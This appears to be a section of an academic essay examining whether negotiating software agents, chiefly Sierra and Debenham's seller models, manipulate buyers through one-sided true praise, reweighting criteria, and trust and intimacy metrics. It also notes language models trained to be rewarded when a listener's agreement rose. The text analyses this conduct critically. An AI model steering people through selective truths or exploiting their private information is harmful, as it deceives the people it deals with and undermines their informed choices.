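Micheli himself rejects these definitions, partly because people argue even with opponents they have no hope of convincing. He would define argument by its aims of justifying a position and opposing it to a rival one. If he is right, people can argue without trying to influence anyone, though it is still ordinary to try.

Fitting reasons to an audience is also old advice. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca held that arguers must start from what their audience accepts, and Aristotle had recommended much the same. Nettel (2010), in *The Enthymeme Between Persuasion And Argumentation*, describes a school director who tells a meeting of parents how smoking raises the risk of lung cancer. To move them further, she adds figures on how children perform after the trauma of a parent's serious illness. She is playing on their emotions, but Nettel denies that this is manipulation. The director's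 reasons are good, and she isn't after a hidden benefit. She also has no control over who falls ill, so she is warning the parents rather than threatening them. The car seller does benefit, but the benefit is not really hidden.

One could reply that the director's figures are relevant to the question, whereas the seller may not care whether its words are. Van Eemeren's work on strategic manoeuvring suggests how to tell such cases apart. Arguers may choose the most effective points, appeals and wording, but only from among the moves that a reasonable discussion allows. They commit a fallacy if they break that limit in order to win.

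Suppose the buyer has three small children and the voters were judging how well cars carry child seats. The result of the vote is then a true and relevant point in the car's favor, which she can weigh against her grandmother's difficulty. The seller mentioned it for its effect, but a friend with no stake in the sale might have mentioned it too.

The seller's other reply, that old people like the ride, is worse. It is an enthymeme, an argument that leaves a premise or a conclusion unstated. Nettel defends such omissions by arguing that the audience already believes the missing premise and can supply it. Here the missing premise is that the grandmother will be inside the car. The buyer has just denied this, so the reply can only persuade a buyer who doesn't notice that it depends on that premise.

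Most accounts of manipulation would cover a seller that counts on a lapse in the buyer's reasoning. Sierra and Debenham's seller doesn't plan on one, because its rule only compares concepts and doesn't predict how the buyer will respond. The premise behind the charge of manipulation therefore doesn't quite describe their seller. It better describes the language models that Han and colleagues trained, which were rewarded when the listener's agreement rose.

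### Using criteria the buyer hasn't noticed

Good advisers routinely infer what people would like before those people have thought of it. A camera seller, for example, might infer from a request to photograph a duck that the buyer would like a waterproof model. McKenna discusses Dan Kahan's advice to present climate change to conservatives as an opportunity for businesses to innovate. The speaker is using the listeners' political values, and the listeners may not realise that those values had kept them from taking the evidence seriously. McKenna thinks that a listener who changes her mind as a result does so rationally, because the framing has removed an obstacle and she is now responding to the evidence.

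A critic could answer that a seller may use the same kind of knowledge against the buyer. Breakey offers a "sunlight test" to separate the two uses. A practice fails if it works only when the other person doesn't understand it or hasn't agreed to it. The camera seller could say, "You asked about a duck, so I assume you'd like something waterproof." Saying this would help the buyer as much as silently acting on the inference, and she could correct the assumption if she only photographs ducks from indoors.

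The seller also estimates the most the buyer would pay. This use of the counterpart model fails the test, because the seller could not announce, "I think you would go up to €400, so I'm asking for €390," and expect to get €390. It may still be fair, because both sides in a bargain usually keep their limits secret and expect the other to do the same. But if the seller has said it is only there to help, the buyer has no reason to guard her limit.

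### Changing what the buyer cares about

Changing someone's criteria isn't always an imposition. People learn what to look for in a car by talking to others who know about cars. If Sierra and Debenham are right that buyers seldom have settled preferences, there may be nothing for the seller to override.

It can take very little to change the outcome, though. In the table below, the buyer compares two cars on safety and price (the scores are invented).

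| Car | Safety | Price | Score with equal weights | Score with 60% of the weight on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LandMonster | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Hatchback | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.68 |

With equal weights, she prefers the hatchback. If *w* is the weight on safety, the two cars tie when 0.9*w* + 0.4(1 − *w*) = 0.6*w* + 0.8(1 − *w*), which gives *w* = 4/7, or about 57%. The seller of the LandMonster can change her preference by moving the weight on safety from 50% to just above 57%, without disputing either car's safety or price.

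The seller might do this by giving her a reason, for instance that she drives three children along a motorway every day. Or it might just tell her that safety ought to come first. McKenna reports an argument by Neil Levy that suggests when a bare recommendation like this deserves some weight. An employer that automatically enrols new staff in a pension scheme in effect recommends it. Levy thinks this is evidence in the scheme's favour, at least if the staff have grounds to believe their employer isn't taking advantage of them.

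A friend who tells the buyer to put safety first gives her evidence that she should. The same advice is much weaker evidence when it comes from the seller of a safe, expensive car, because that seller would probably have praised low prices if it had been selling a cheap hatchback. The seller's advice may still be right for her, but partly by luck. If she gives it as much weight as a friend's advice, she is making a mistake, and a seller that relies on that mistake is manipulating her.

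### What the charge leaves out

Suppose a doctor wants a taxi driver to take tablets for high blood pressure, and she chooses her words for their effect. She has gathered from his conversation that he dreads losing his licence, so she mentions that a stroke could make him lose his job. He had never thought about strokes, so this gives him a new criterion for deciding. The doctor has done everything the seller is accused of, but few people would say that she has misused his way of deciding.

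She also meets a definition of rational persuasion by Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas, which McKenna quotes. On their definition, one person rationally persuades another if she changes his attitude only by giving him reasons, he changes it because he recognises some of those reasons, and she intends all of this. A seller that mentions a real merit can satisfy these conditions too. The definition doesn't require a persuader to answer objections.

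The doctor would look much more manipulative if she would have said the same things even about tablets that were wrong for him. *Manipulation*, an entry on the website of the French research laboratory ICAR, describes manipulating people as using them as objects or instruments, which would fit a doctor who talked about strokes only to meet a prescribing target. The charge of manipulation therefore also requires that the persuader would have used the same words whether or not those words gave the counterpart a good reason. Gorin and Klenk both include a similar condition in their definitions. With this condition, the charge is fairly strong but applies only to indifferent persuaders. Leaving an objection unanswered is poor evidence of indifference, since a caring friend might do it too.

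Even a caring persuader can press good reasons too hard. McKenna takes from George Tsai the case of Peter, who bombards his daughter Claire with arguments for going to law school instead of studying philosophy. Claire might be rational to accept the arguments, but her father's insistence gets in the way of her working out for herself what she wants to do. In another of McKenna's cases, a doctor argues at length for a device to treat a patient's chronic condition, but he can say little about what the device is like to live with because he doesn't have the condition.

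A car buyer can usually leave the shop and doesn't have to see the seller afterwards. A buying agent instructed to keep talking until it buys something can't leave as easily. Sierra and Debenham's seller repeats earlier praise when it runs out of new praise.

The last step of the charge, from misuse to manipulation, is also open to doubt, since a careless or tactless persuader might misuse someone's way of deciding without manipulating them. Breakey reports that Ana Laura Nettel and Georges Roque (2012) find two elements in manipulation. These are dissimulation, especially about the persuader's aims and how it plans to achieve them, and constraint, which can consist of leaving out relevant reasons or alternatives. They don't have the same worry about argument, because listeners who accept reasonable arguments have consented to the change. Breakey broadly agrees but thinks they overlook the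 case of a persuader who offers sound arguments but deliberately suppresses evidence on the other side.

On Nettel and Roque's analysis, Sierra and Debenham's seller constrains the buyer because it can offer only favourable statements. Whether it also dissimulates depends on what it claims to be doing.

### True but one-sided

Sierra and Debenham defend their approach on two grounds. The agent conveys "what is so" and doesn't dwell on where its partner is wrong. It also tries to lead the partner to believe what the agent thinks is in the partner's best interests, "although it may not be in fact".

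The defence that the seller's statements are true is weaker than it looks, because the seller is the buyer's only source on what the goods can do and has positive statements for every criterion but no negative ones. Sierra and Debenham assume that the seller answers questions as accurately as an instruction booklet would, but the buyer has to think of the questions. A buyer who never asks about her old files won't find out that the drawing software can't open them.

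McKenna describes a similar case in which a historian claims to set out the plain facts but selects those that flatter a favourite figure. McKenna calls this clearly manipulative but allows that it may also be rational persuasion. If McKenna is right, manipulation and rational persuasion overlap, and the rough definition of manipulation as influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion is too simple.

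How far one-sided praise misleads a buyer depends on whether she allows for it. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that a car suits her family, and will buy it if her estimate rises above 50%. The seller then says something favourable about the car. Since the seller has favourable statements for every kind of car, she would have heard one whether or not this car was suitable. The bare fact that the seller found something nice to say therefore tells her nothing, and her estimate should stay at 30%. If she assumes instead that the seller could praise every suitable car but only 30% of unsuitable ones, her estimate rises to

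0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.59,

and she buys the car.

Praise is also better evidence when few unsuitable cars could earn it, so coming first in a national vote counts for more than having a cheerful colour. But Sierra and Debenham's agents take what they observe at face value and attach a probability to it. That probability could be lowered to allow for one-sided selection, but Sierra and Debenham don't describe doing this.

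Breakey accepts a seller's excuse that everyone knows sellers are biased. The excuse doesn't fit Sierra and Debenham's seller well, because they want its partners to feel that it treats them well and acts "for the right reasons". Breakey observes that persuaders are more persuasive when they seem to be honest brokers, and he thinks the wrong lies in appearing to give a full account while giving a partial one. The more the seller wins the buyer's trust, the less it can claim that she should have known it was biased.

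The defence from good intentions works better for honest mistakes. Suppose the seller believes that the LandMonster is the safest family car because the seller's test results are two years out of date. It tells the buyer this, and she buys the car. The reason it gave her was bad, but it would have withdrawn it had it known, so on most accounts it hasn't manipulated her. If the designers knew that the results were out of date and left them in because they helped sales, the program's sincerity would be no defence for the designers.

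Good intentions don't excuse suppression. Breakey calls Anna a rational manipulator for withholding facts from Bob, even though she was sincere. He also counts burying an awkward fact in the small print as suppression.

It is also doubtful whether the seller has the belief that Sierra and Debenham attribute to it. Its model of the buyer estimates what she is likely to accept, and its rule for choosing a reply doesn't compare the car with others that might suit her better. For this defence to apply, a seller would need to estimate how well each car would serve the buyer if she knew everything the seller knows, and to stop praising any car that scored badly.

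### The prosecutor and the perfect judge

Some persuaders gain from one-sidedness even when the listener fully accounts for it. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants correct verdicts. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses which tests to run and which witnesses to call, but he must report the full result truthfully, and the judge knows what investigation he chose.

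Without an investigation, the judge would acquit everyone, since each defendant is probably innocent. An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead her to convict 30 defendants in every 100. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones.

| Of 100 defendants | Result points to guilt | Result points to innocence |
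|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent | 30 | 40 |

When the result points to guilt, the defendant is as likely to be guilty as innocent. The judge is then indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and the model assumes that she convicts. She therefore convicts 60 of every 100 defendants, although she knows that only 30 are guilty.

The prosecutor can do this because he loses no convictions when results point to innocence. The judge would have acquitted those 40 defendants anyway. He can add innocent defendants to the group that looks guilty until they make up half of it, so if the proportion of guilty defendants is *p*, and *p* is below a half, he can get convictions in a proportion 2*p* of cases.

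The judge gains nothing from the prosecutor's investigation. If she acquitted everyone, 70 of her 100 verdicts would be correct and 30 guilty people would go free. With the investigation, she convicts 30 guilty people and acquits 40 innocent ones, so 70 verdicts are again correct, but she also convicts 30 innocent people.

Kamenica and Gentzkow use the word "manipulating" for what the prosecutor intends, although he has hidden nothing from the judge and she reasons without error. The belief he gives her doesn't fall short of any ideal either. Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, points out that a listener like her has well-calibrated beliefs, so half of the defendants she thinks are 50% likely to be guilty really are guilty. On Klenk's account, the prosecutor probably is a manipulator, because he supplies evidence only as a means to convictions and would presumably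 use something else if it worked better. The more natural complaint is that he has abused his control over the investigation, and the innocent defendants have a stronger complaint than the judge.

The answer changes if the judge doesn't know how the prosecutor designed the investigation. If she takes any result that points to guilt as proof, he can choose tests that point to guilt every time, and she will convict all 100 defendants. He still reports every result truthfully, but he now relies on her mistake about what the results mean, which is manipulation on nearly any account.

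Kamenica and Gentzkow apply the same analysis to sellers, who decide how much customers can learn from such things as free trials. Sierra and Debenham's buyer has an advantage over the judge because she chooses which tasks to see. If she asks to see an elderly person get into the car, she has designed that part of the investigation herself. But she lacks a protection that the law gives the accused. As Kamenica notes, the United States Supreme Court ruled in *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) that prosecutors must disclose evidence favourable to the accused, whereas the seller in Sierra and Debenham's model need not disclose anything unfavourable to the car.

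#### When both sides know

When two agents each know that the other is modelling them, they are partly in the judge's position, because each can allow for the other's tactics, such as the "smoke screen" that Sierra and Debenham expect between competing agents. For instance, a seller that suspects a camera buyer of bluffing will give her requests less weight.

A buyer who bluffs tries to give the seller a false belief, so on Noggle's 1996 account she is the one manipulating. Most people would be more lenient, as they are towards bluffing in poker, where the players know that others will bluff and have agreed to play. By the same reasoning, the seller may keep its inferences to itself. The buyer has a compelling reason to expect this suppression, so the seller doesn't meet Breakey's condition that the other side has no such reason.

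But the judge knows exactly how the prosecutor's investigation works, while most buyers know only that the seller has some model of them. Such a buyer can be suspicious, but she can't calculate how much to discount what she hears, and if she discounts too much, she will ignore good advice. If one agent has records of ten thousand earlier sales and the other has none, mutual awareness makes the influence less hidden but leaves the contest unequal, and the buyer may still be unable to correct for it.

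### A verdict on each of the five aims

The table below applies the four accounts of manipulation to Sierra and Debenham's five aims. It assumes the seller makes only true statements, thinks the purchase would be good for the buyer, and chooses its statements by how likely they are to sell the car. The buyer knows she is dealing with a seller but doesn't know what it has inferred about her.

| Aim | Hidden influence | Bypassing or subverting reason | Noggle's 1996 account | Klenk's account |
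|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discover her criteria | No | No | No | No |
| Model how she applies them | No | No | No | No |
| Influence how she rates the car | No | Yes, if it relies on her not allowing for one-sided praise | No | Yes |
| Influence how much each criterion matters | No | Yes, if it relies on pressure instead of reasons | No | Yes |
| Introduce new criteria | Yes, if the question passes for a neutral enquiry | No, if the criterion bears on her needs | No | Yes |

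The seller only gains information by discovering and modelling the buyer's criteria, so those steps alone can't be manipulation. A question that also plants a criterion, like the one about using a camera near water, belongs in the last row.

On Noggle's account, the seller never manipulates the buyer, because it isn't leading her astray by its own standards. This seems too lenient. A program with no view on how much safety should matter can't try to make the buyer give safety a weight it considers wrong, so it avoids the charge of manipulation simply because its designers never gave it a view. Klenk's account is too strict, at least for anyone who thinks that manipulation is normally wrong. It counts a seller as manipulative even when it offers the buyer exactly the right car for excellent reasons, if it would have said the same about any car.

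The most plausible view lies between these two. Influencing how the buyer rates the car is ordinary advocacy if she can take into account that the seller chose which facts to present, and manipulation if the seller relies on her not doing so. Changing the weights she gives her criteria, or introducing new criteria, deserves more suspicion, because the seller is then helping to set the standard by which she will judge its car. Sierra and Debenham's seller introduces criteria "when it is strategic to do so", that is, when doing so benefits the seller.

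An auditor could test whether this is happening with artificial agents by running the same seller twice on the same opening messages from the buyer, once with only LandMonsters to sell and once with only hatchbacks. If the seller brings up safety when it has LandMonsters and running costs when it has hatchbacks, its stock is determining what it tells her to care about. If it asks the same questions both times, it is probably trying to find out what she needs, even if it then recommends the only car it has.

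## Trust, intimacy and balance over many exchanges

A seller that steers a buyer towards the wrong car may make that sale but lose later ones. Sierra and Debenham's agents therefore choose their arguments partly for the effect on their relationship with the other agent. Debenham and Sierra define that relationship as the whole history of the two agents' arguments. An agent can't reread hundreds of conversations before every reply, so *The LOGIC Negotiation Model* (Sierra and Debenham, 2007) proposes a way to summarise them.

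### Scoring a conversation

LOGIC stands for five kinds of information that negotiators prepare before they meet. Sierra and Debenham take them from *Getting to Yes*, a handbook on negotiation.

- Legitimacy: the facts and standards that bear on whether a deal is fair, such as what other shops charge for the same camera.
- Options: the deals an agent would accept.
- Goals: what it needs or cares about.
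- Independence: what it will do if the talks fail, such as buying from another shop.
- Commitment: what it has already promised to do.

One remark can reveal several of these. In an example from Sierra and Debenham, a buyer says she won't pay more for a bottle of Beaujolais than John charges, which reveals something about both her options and her independence.

After each conversation, the seller scores what it gained in a table with two rows and five columns. (All the scores, prices and rates in this section's trading examples are invented.)

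| | Legitimacy | Options | Goals | Independence | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information gained | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Utility gained | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The top row mostly measures how much uncertainty the conversation removed. Suppose the only offer is a camera for €80, and the seller thinks the buyer is equally likely to accept or refuse, which is one bit of uncertainty. If the buyer's remarks make the seller 92% sure that she will accept, 0.4 bits remain, so the seller has gained 0.6 bits of information about her options. Sierra and Debenham suggest measuring legitimacy differently, by the rise in the seller's confidence in what the buyer says.

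The bottom row measures how much the conversation benefits the seller. Sierra and Debenham concede that this can be hard to define. If someone tells an agent that today is Tuesday, the agent can calculate how much uncertainty this removes, but it may not know how much the information is worth.

The seller then fills in a second table with its estimate of what the buyer gained. The balance of the conversation is the first table minus the second, cell by cell. If the buyer gained 0.1 about the seller's options, the balance in that cell is 0.5 in the seller's favour.

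### From one conversation to a relationship

Intimacy is a pair of running tables, one for what each side has gained from the other over all their conversations. After each conversation, the agent updates every cell:

new value = ν × value of this conversation + (1 − ν) × old value,

where ν is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.3, an old value of 0.2 and a conversation worth 0.6, the new value is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.32. If the buyer's cell also stood at 0.2 and she gained 0.1, hers falls to 0.17. The balance of the relationship in that cell is now 0.15 in the seller's favour.

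When the agents stop talking, each value drifts towards a resting value, which Sierra and Debenham call the agent's reputation. If the gap between the two shrinks by a tenth in each idle period, a value of 0.32 changes over ten periods to about 0.14 with a reputation of 0.05, or about 0.44 with a reputation of 0.5. An agent with a better reputation than its conduct deserves can therefore improve its standing by staying silent.

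The seller also has a long-term target for each relationship, and in each conversation it aims for a value slightly closer to that target. Suppose its running value for what the buyer gains is 0.2 and its target is 0.5. If it moves a fifth of the way to the target, it will try to give her 0.26 this time, perhaps by telling her slightly more than usual about the deals it would accept. It expects her to be more forthcoming too, and if she falls far short, it may end the negotiation.

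Balance is also evidence of how the other agent sees the relationship. Sierra and Debenham suggest that a partner who answers every question and asks nothing significant in return probably thinks the two are very close. That inference would be risky with an LLM agent, which might answer every question because it tends to oblige anyone who asks.

### Closeness and fairness

People expect different things from strangers and from family. Drawing on psychological studies, Sierra and Debenham distinguish three standards of fairness:

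- Equity gives people shares in proportion to what they put in, as when a company pays its profits to shareholders.
- Equality gives everyone the same, as when two friends split a cake that one of them baked.
- Need gives most to whoever needs it most, as when a mother with little food gives it all to her baby.

They expect equity between strangers in business, need within families, and a mixture in between. In their examples, a person applies equity to all five kinds of information with a new trading partner, and need to all five with their children. With their butcher, the person applies need to goals and equity to the other four.

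The agent's rule for accepting a deal includes two settings, greed (*g*) and altruism (*h*), each between 0 and 1. It accepts if it is sufficiently confident that

(partner's need / own need)^h × (own valuation of what it gets / partner's valuation of what it gives)^g × (market value of what it gets / market value of what it gives) ≥ s,

where s is close to 1. Each need is for what that agent would receive.

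Suppose a camera's market value is €100, and the seller estimates that the camera is worth €120 to the buyer. The seller values money at face value and thinks the buyer needs the camera one and a half times as much as the seller needs the money. If the seller is certain of these estimates and s is 1, its lowest acceptable price is as follows.

| Greed | Altruism | Lowest price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | €110 |
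| 0 | 0 | €100 |
| 0 | 1 | €67 |

Sierra and Debenham imagine a relationship passing through these three stages, from equity to equality and then to need. In their account, greed falls as the two agents learn about each other's options, and altruism rises as they learn more of the other four kinds of information.

The label "equity" doesn't fit the opening stage very well. The seller asks for more than the market price because the buyer would benefit a lot from the camera, regardless of what she herself contributes. The middle stage, where each side gives and receives the same market value, seems closer to equity.

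In the last stage, a buyer gains by exaggerating her need. If she convinces the seller that she needs the camera twice as much as the seller needs the money, the price drops to €50. Agents in the model have some protection against false claims about needs, because an honest institution reports what everyone does. If a buyer says she is hungry and then buys a book, the seller can conclude that she wanted something other than food. But these reports don't expose a buyer who exaggerates her need for a camera and then buys one, because the purchase is consistent with her claim.

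The way the agent calculates intimacy may also undo the progress between old partners. Suppose a café orders the same coffee from the same supplier every month. Each already knows the other's needs and prices, so their conversations remove hardly any uncertainty, and the information values fall towards zero. A value of 0.32 falls to 0.22 after one such conversation and to 0.16 after two. Their beliefs about each other fade between orders, which leaves a little to relearn, but the model still rates two agents that know everything about each other as less close than two that are still learning. If greed depends on these values, it will rise again as the partners have less left to reveal.

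### Measuring trust

Trust, in this model, depends on how well an agent's words match later events. Debenham (2009), in *Modelling Trust, Honour and Reliability in Business Relationships*, restates the measure. For each statement or promise, the agent has two probability distributions over what might happen next. One describes ideal conduct, the best it could reasonably hope for. The other describes what it expects from this partner on past form. Trust is one minus the relative entropy between them:

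trust = 1 − Σ P_ideal × log(P_ideal / P_expected),

with the sum running over the possible outcomes.

Suppose a supplier promises to deliver tomorrow, and the buyer's ideal is a 90% chance of on-time delivery and a 10% chance of late delivery. The table uses natural logarithms.

| Expected chance of on-time delivery | Trust |
|---|---|
| 10% | −0.76 |
| 50% | 0.63 |
| 80% | 0.96 |
| 90% | 1.00 |
| 99% | 0.86 |

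In the last row, the buyer trusts a supplier that is nearly always on time less than one that is late a fifth of the time. This odd result occurs because relative entropy measures any departure from the ideal, even one for the better. A buyer can avoid it by setting a very high ideal. Sierra and Debenham also offer a measure that needs no ideal, based on how likely the outcome is to be better than what the partner promised.

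The agent averages trust over similar statements, giving more weight to the kinds its partner is likely to make next. It can therefore trust someone about one thing and not another. Debenham and Sierra, in *A Map of Trust Between Trading Partners*, give the example of believing John when he promises good cheese, but not when he says who supplies his wine. Evidence about one product also affects the agent's expectations of related ones, so if John delivers poor cheese, the agent will slightly lower its expectations of his wine.

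Sierra and Debenham distinguish trust from intimacy and understanding, which also grow over a relationship. Trust is an agent's belief that its partner's commitments are true. Intimacy, in their later definition, is how much the agent knows of the partner's private information. Understanding is how much it knows about what the partner likes. For example, if a buyer apparently chose a kitchen mixer because it was easy to carry, the seller will expect her to prefer a sewing machine that is too.

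An agent can have any of these without the others. A supplier that delivers on time for years but reveals nothing about its business may earn trust without intimacy. Someone who has seen a dishonest rival's accounts has intimacy with the rival but does not trust it. And a shop may know that a customer likes light appliances but not how much she can spend.

### Trusting a one-sided seller

A seller that makes only true claims in its own favour loses no trust by this measure. The people did vote for the LandMonster, so when the buyer checks that claim, her trust in the seller stays the same or rises. The measure does not count the fault that the seller left out.

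It can even favour the one-sided seller over a candid one. Suppose the buyer's ideal is that 99% of statements turn out true. One seller sticks to safe praise, and 99% of what it says is true. Another volunteers forecasts of possible problems, such as when the battery will need replacing, and is right 80% of the time. The first scores 1.00 and the second 0.82, so the buyer will trust the first more, even though it told her less about the car's problems.

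*Building Relationships with Trust*, a later chapter by Sierra and Debenham, partly fixes this. It defines trust as an estimate of how an agent will value what it receives after using it. A car may match the contract exactly and still disappoint after months of driving. Under this definition, a commitment means "attempting to act" in the partner's interest as well as doing what the contract specifies. If the buyer's grandmother has to stay at home every Sunday because of the car, the buyer will rate the purchase "bad" and trust the seller less next time.

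The new measure only works if the buyer finds out what she has missed. Suppose the LandMonster is adequate, but a cheaper hatchback on the same forecourt would have suited her better. If the seller never mentioned it, she may rate her purchase "good" and go back to the same seller. The measure also penalises a candid seller for bad luck, since the buyer may be unhappy with a car that was the best choice on the evidence.

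The chapter acknowledges that what an agent could have said but didn't may matter as much as what it said, and refers to a separate measure of confidentiality. Measuring omissions is difficult because the buyer would have to know what the seller knew. She could ask directly whether the car has any faults that matter to her. If the seller answered "none" and this later proved false, the original trust measure would count it against the seller.

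### What a partner can do with what it knows

The more two agents reveal to each other, the more each can use against the other. The greedy seller in the camera example asks for at least €110 because it knows that the camera is worth €120 to the buyer. If it thought that she valued the camera at only €100, it would accept €100, so revealing how much she wanted the camera has cost her €10.

In Sierra and Debenham's plan, the buyer gets something in return for its private information, because greed falls as the agents grow closer. But each agent sets its own levels of greed and altruism, which its partner can't see. The model doesn't prevent a seller from collecting the buyer's private information and keeping its greed at 1. Whether the seller would lose by doing this depends on the incentives in repeated dealings.

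Balance offers the buyer some protection, because the seller can't learn much if she stops answering when it gives nothing in return. However, the top row counts bits of information, which are a poor guide to how much harm the information could do. A buyer who reveals whether she would pay €120 may give away one bit, and so may a seller who reveals whether it will restock next week. The exchange is balanced in bits, but only the buyer's answer affects the price. The utility row is supposed to capture this difference, but Sierra and Debenham find it hard to define.

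In *A Map of Trust Between Trading Partners*, Debenham and Sierra call this danger the "dark side" of trust. Their agent keeps a separate record of how far each partner respects confidences. Suppose it sells a case of apples to a customer at cost and asks her to keep the price secret. Moments later a stranger asks for a quote on a case of apples, which is a little suspicious. The agent quotes a fair market price and the stranger refuses, which is more suspicious. Then the first customer asks for another case at the same low price, and the agent suspects that she is buying it for the stranger.

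To keep this record, the agent notes how much confidential information it has given each partner and how much it estimates has leaked. Both amounts fade with time. Debenham and Sierra say that judging what counts as evidence of a leak is the hard part, and they leave that to the agent's designer. They also suggest testing a partner by starting a false rumour and watching where it spreads, although this means deceiving the partner.

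They define respecting a confidence as neither passing the information on nor using it against the agent that gave it, but their method checks only whether it was passed on, by scanning what other agents say for signs that they know the secret. A seller that learns how much a buyer would pay and raises its price without telling anyone leaves no such signs. This abuse is more likely in ordinary trade, and the buyer could detect it only by comparing her price with what others paid.

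### Assuming that the partner thinks alike

To calculate balance, an agent needs to know what its partner gained from a conversation. Sierra and Debenham have the agent assume that its partner reasons the same way it does. This is odd, because agents in their theory put much effort into discovering how their partners' criteria differ from their own.

If each agent wrongly assumes that the other values information as it does, both can feel cheated. Suppose a seller gives a buyer a long account of its suppliers. The seller would have found this very informative, so it scores her gain at 0.5. It learned 0.3 from her, so it thinks she owes it 0.2. But the buyer doesn't care about suppliers and gained only 0.05. She assumes the seller gained 0.5 from her remarks, because she would have, so she thinks it owes her 0.45. If each waits for the other to make up the difference, the conversation may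 end even though neither has acted unfairly.

The later chapter adds a "reflection model", the agent's estimate of what its partner knows about it. This is an improvement, since an agent usually has a good idea of what it has told someone. But the model doesn't cover which facts the partner cares about. To account for this, the agent could estimate the partner's criteria and count only information that bears on them. In the example, the seller would have noticed that the buyer never asked about suppliers, and would have scored the account close to zero.

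The problem is probably smaller between two copies of the same program, which reason alike, though their principals may still need different things. It is larger when one agent stores probabilities and the other is an LLM agent, because the LLM agent may have no distributions from which to calculate its gain.

### What the tests covered

Neither the 2007 paper nor Debenham's restatement reports an experiment. Both mention plans to add the model to a commercial purchasing tool, which Debenham says some users had criticised for ignoring long-term relationships.

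Harbers, Verbrugge and colleagues, including Sierra and Debenham, tested the trust part in *The examination of an information-based approach to trust*. They used a simulated art market, the ART test-bed, in which agents compete to appraise paintings for clients, and those with more accurate appraisals win more clients. Each agent is expert in some periods of art and can buy opinions from others about the rest. A dishonest agent can take the payment and send a worthless opinion, or none.

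The test agent began by trusting everyone fully. Once it learned a painting's true value, it graded the opinions it had received, and it stopped dealing with any agent whose trust score fell below 0.5. Only one of its two versions gave old experiences less weight than recent ones. Both versions played games with an agent that always cheated and a naive agent that trusted everyone. They also faced an agent that was honest for ten rounds and then began to cheat.

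| Test agent | Opponent | Test agent's clients | Opponent's clients | Test agent's money | Opponent's money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't forget | Always cheats | 26.4 | 24.5 | 40,700 | 45,957 |
| Forgets | Always cheats | 25.0 | 25.9 | 40,262 | 47,975 |
| Doesn't forget | Starts to cheat | 6.6 | 33.4 | 25,817 | 44,189 |
| Forgets | Starts to cheat | 18.8 | 21.2 | 33,864 | 36,211 |

Forgetting almost tripled the test agent's clients against the partner that turned dishonest, but made no significant difference against the constant cheat. This fits a point in Sierra and Debenham's later chapter, that a plain count of good and bad deals can't distinguish a partner that is getting worse from one that is improving.

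Harbers and colleagues conclude that the approach is suitable for modelling trust, and their agent did learn whom to avoid. Yet the cheats finished with more money in all four rows. The constant cheat probably profited from the naive agent, which never stopped paying it. So this measure can protect an agent reasonably well without making cheating unprofitable, at least while there are others to cheat.

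The test agent also differed from the published model in ways that could matter. Harbers and colleagues calculated relative entropy in the opposite direction, from the expected distribution to the ideal one. For the supplier that delivers on time half the time, this gives a trust score of 0.49 instead of 0.63. With a threshold of 0.5, their version would reject that supplier, while the published one would keep it. They also had to work out much of the treatment of reputation themselves, and they warn that the agent's opponents were few and simple.

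The art market did not include intimacy, balance or changing standards of fairness, so it did not test those parts of the model. A test could have pairs of agents trade for many rounds, some with the balance rule and some without, and include sellers that use what they learn to raise their prices. If the rule works, buyers that follow it should reveal less to those sellers and pay less over all the rounds.

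## Whether repeated argument makes agents honest and cooperative

How well the threat of losing a partner's future business keeps an agent honest depends on how patient the agent is and how likely its partner is to catch it. In the simulated art market, the agents that cheated ended up with more money than the agent that had learned to avoid them, which counts against the common argument that agents won't mislead each other if they expect to meet again.

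### When honesty pays

Suppose a coffee supplier earns 10 a month from a café if it describes its coffee honestly. It earns 40 a month if it misleads the café, until the café notices and leaves for good. (All the numbers in this section's trading examples are invented.)

The supplier's discount factor, *d*, is the value today of earning 1 next month. If the supplier discounts the future only because the café might close or move away, *d* is the chance that trade can continue for another month, and it can then expect 1/(1 − *d*) months of trade. Honesty is worth 10 + 10*d* + 10*d*² and so on, which adds up to

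10 / (1 − *d*).

If the café notices with probability *q* each month, and the supplier keeps what it earned that month, misleading the café is worth

40 / (1 − *d*(1 − *q*)).

Honesty pays at least as well when *d* is at least 3/(3 + *q*).

| Chance of detection each month | Lowest discount factor at which honesty pays | Expected months of trade at that discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.75 | 4 |
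| 50% | 0.86 | 7 |
| 10% | 0.97 | 31 |
| 1% | 0.997 | 301 |

The supplier can't avoid this condition by misleading the café only occasionally. Misleading the café for a single month gains the supplier 30 and puts its future earnings at risk with probability *q*, and the thresholds work out the same.

Selective truth is usually harder to detect than a lie. Suppose *d* is 0.9, so honesty is worth 100. If the supplier lies about where the beans come from, the café can ask the importer and has a 50% chance of catching the lie each month, which makes lying worth 73. If the supplier says nothing false but doesn't mention that the beans are a year old, the café might have only a 10% chance of finding out each month, which makes the omission worth 211. A supplier that would never lie to this café therefore has a good reason to leave things out. The café may not count the omission against the supplier,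 since Sierra and Debenham's original measure of trust doesn't account for what a seller leaves unsaid.

Repetition does discourage small omissions. With the same 10% chance of detection, an agent gains more by leaving something out than by being honest only if the omission brings in more than 19 a month.

The café might also blame an honest supplier for a bad batch that was nobody's fault. If it drops an honest supplier with probability *e* each month, the lowest discount factor at which honesty pays becomes 3/(3 + *q* − 4*e*). With a 50% chance of detection and a 5% chance of a false alarm, this is 0.91, compared with 0.86 without false alarms. If the chance of detection falls to 10%, it is more than 1, so even a perfectly patient supplier would mislead the café. An honest supplier would last 20 months on average and earn 200, while a misleading one would last 10 months and earn 400.

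Customers can make honesty more profitable for a less patient supplier by sharing what they find. Suppose the supplier serves ten cafés, and all of them leave if any one catches it. If each café has only a 10% chance of noticing, the chance that at least one does is 65%, and the lowest discount factor at which honesty is more profitable falls from 0.97 to 0.82.

### Building credibility and spending it

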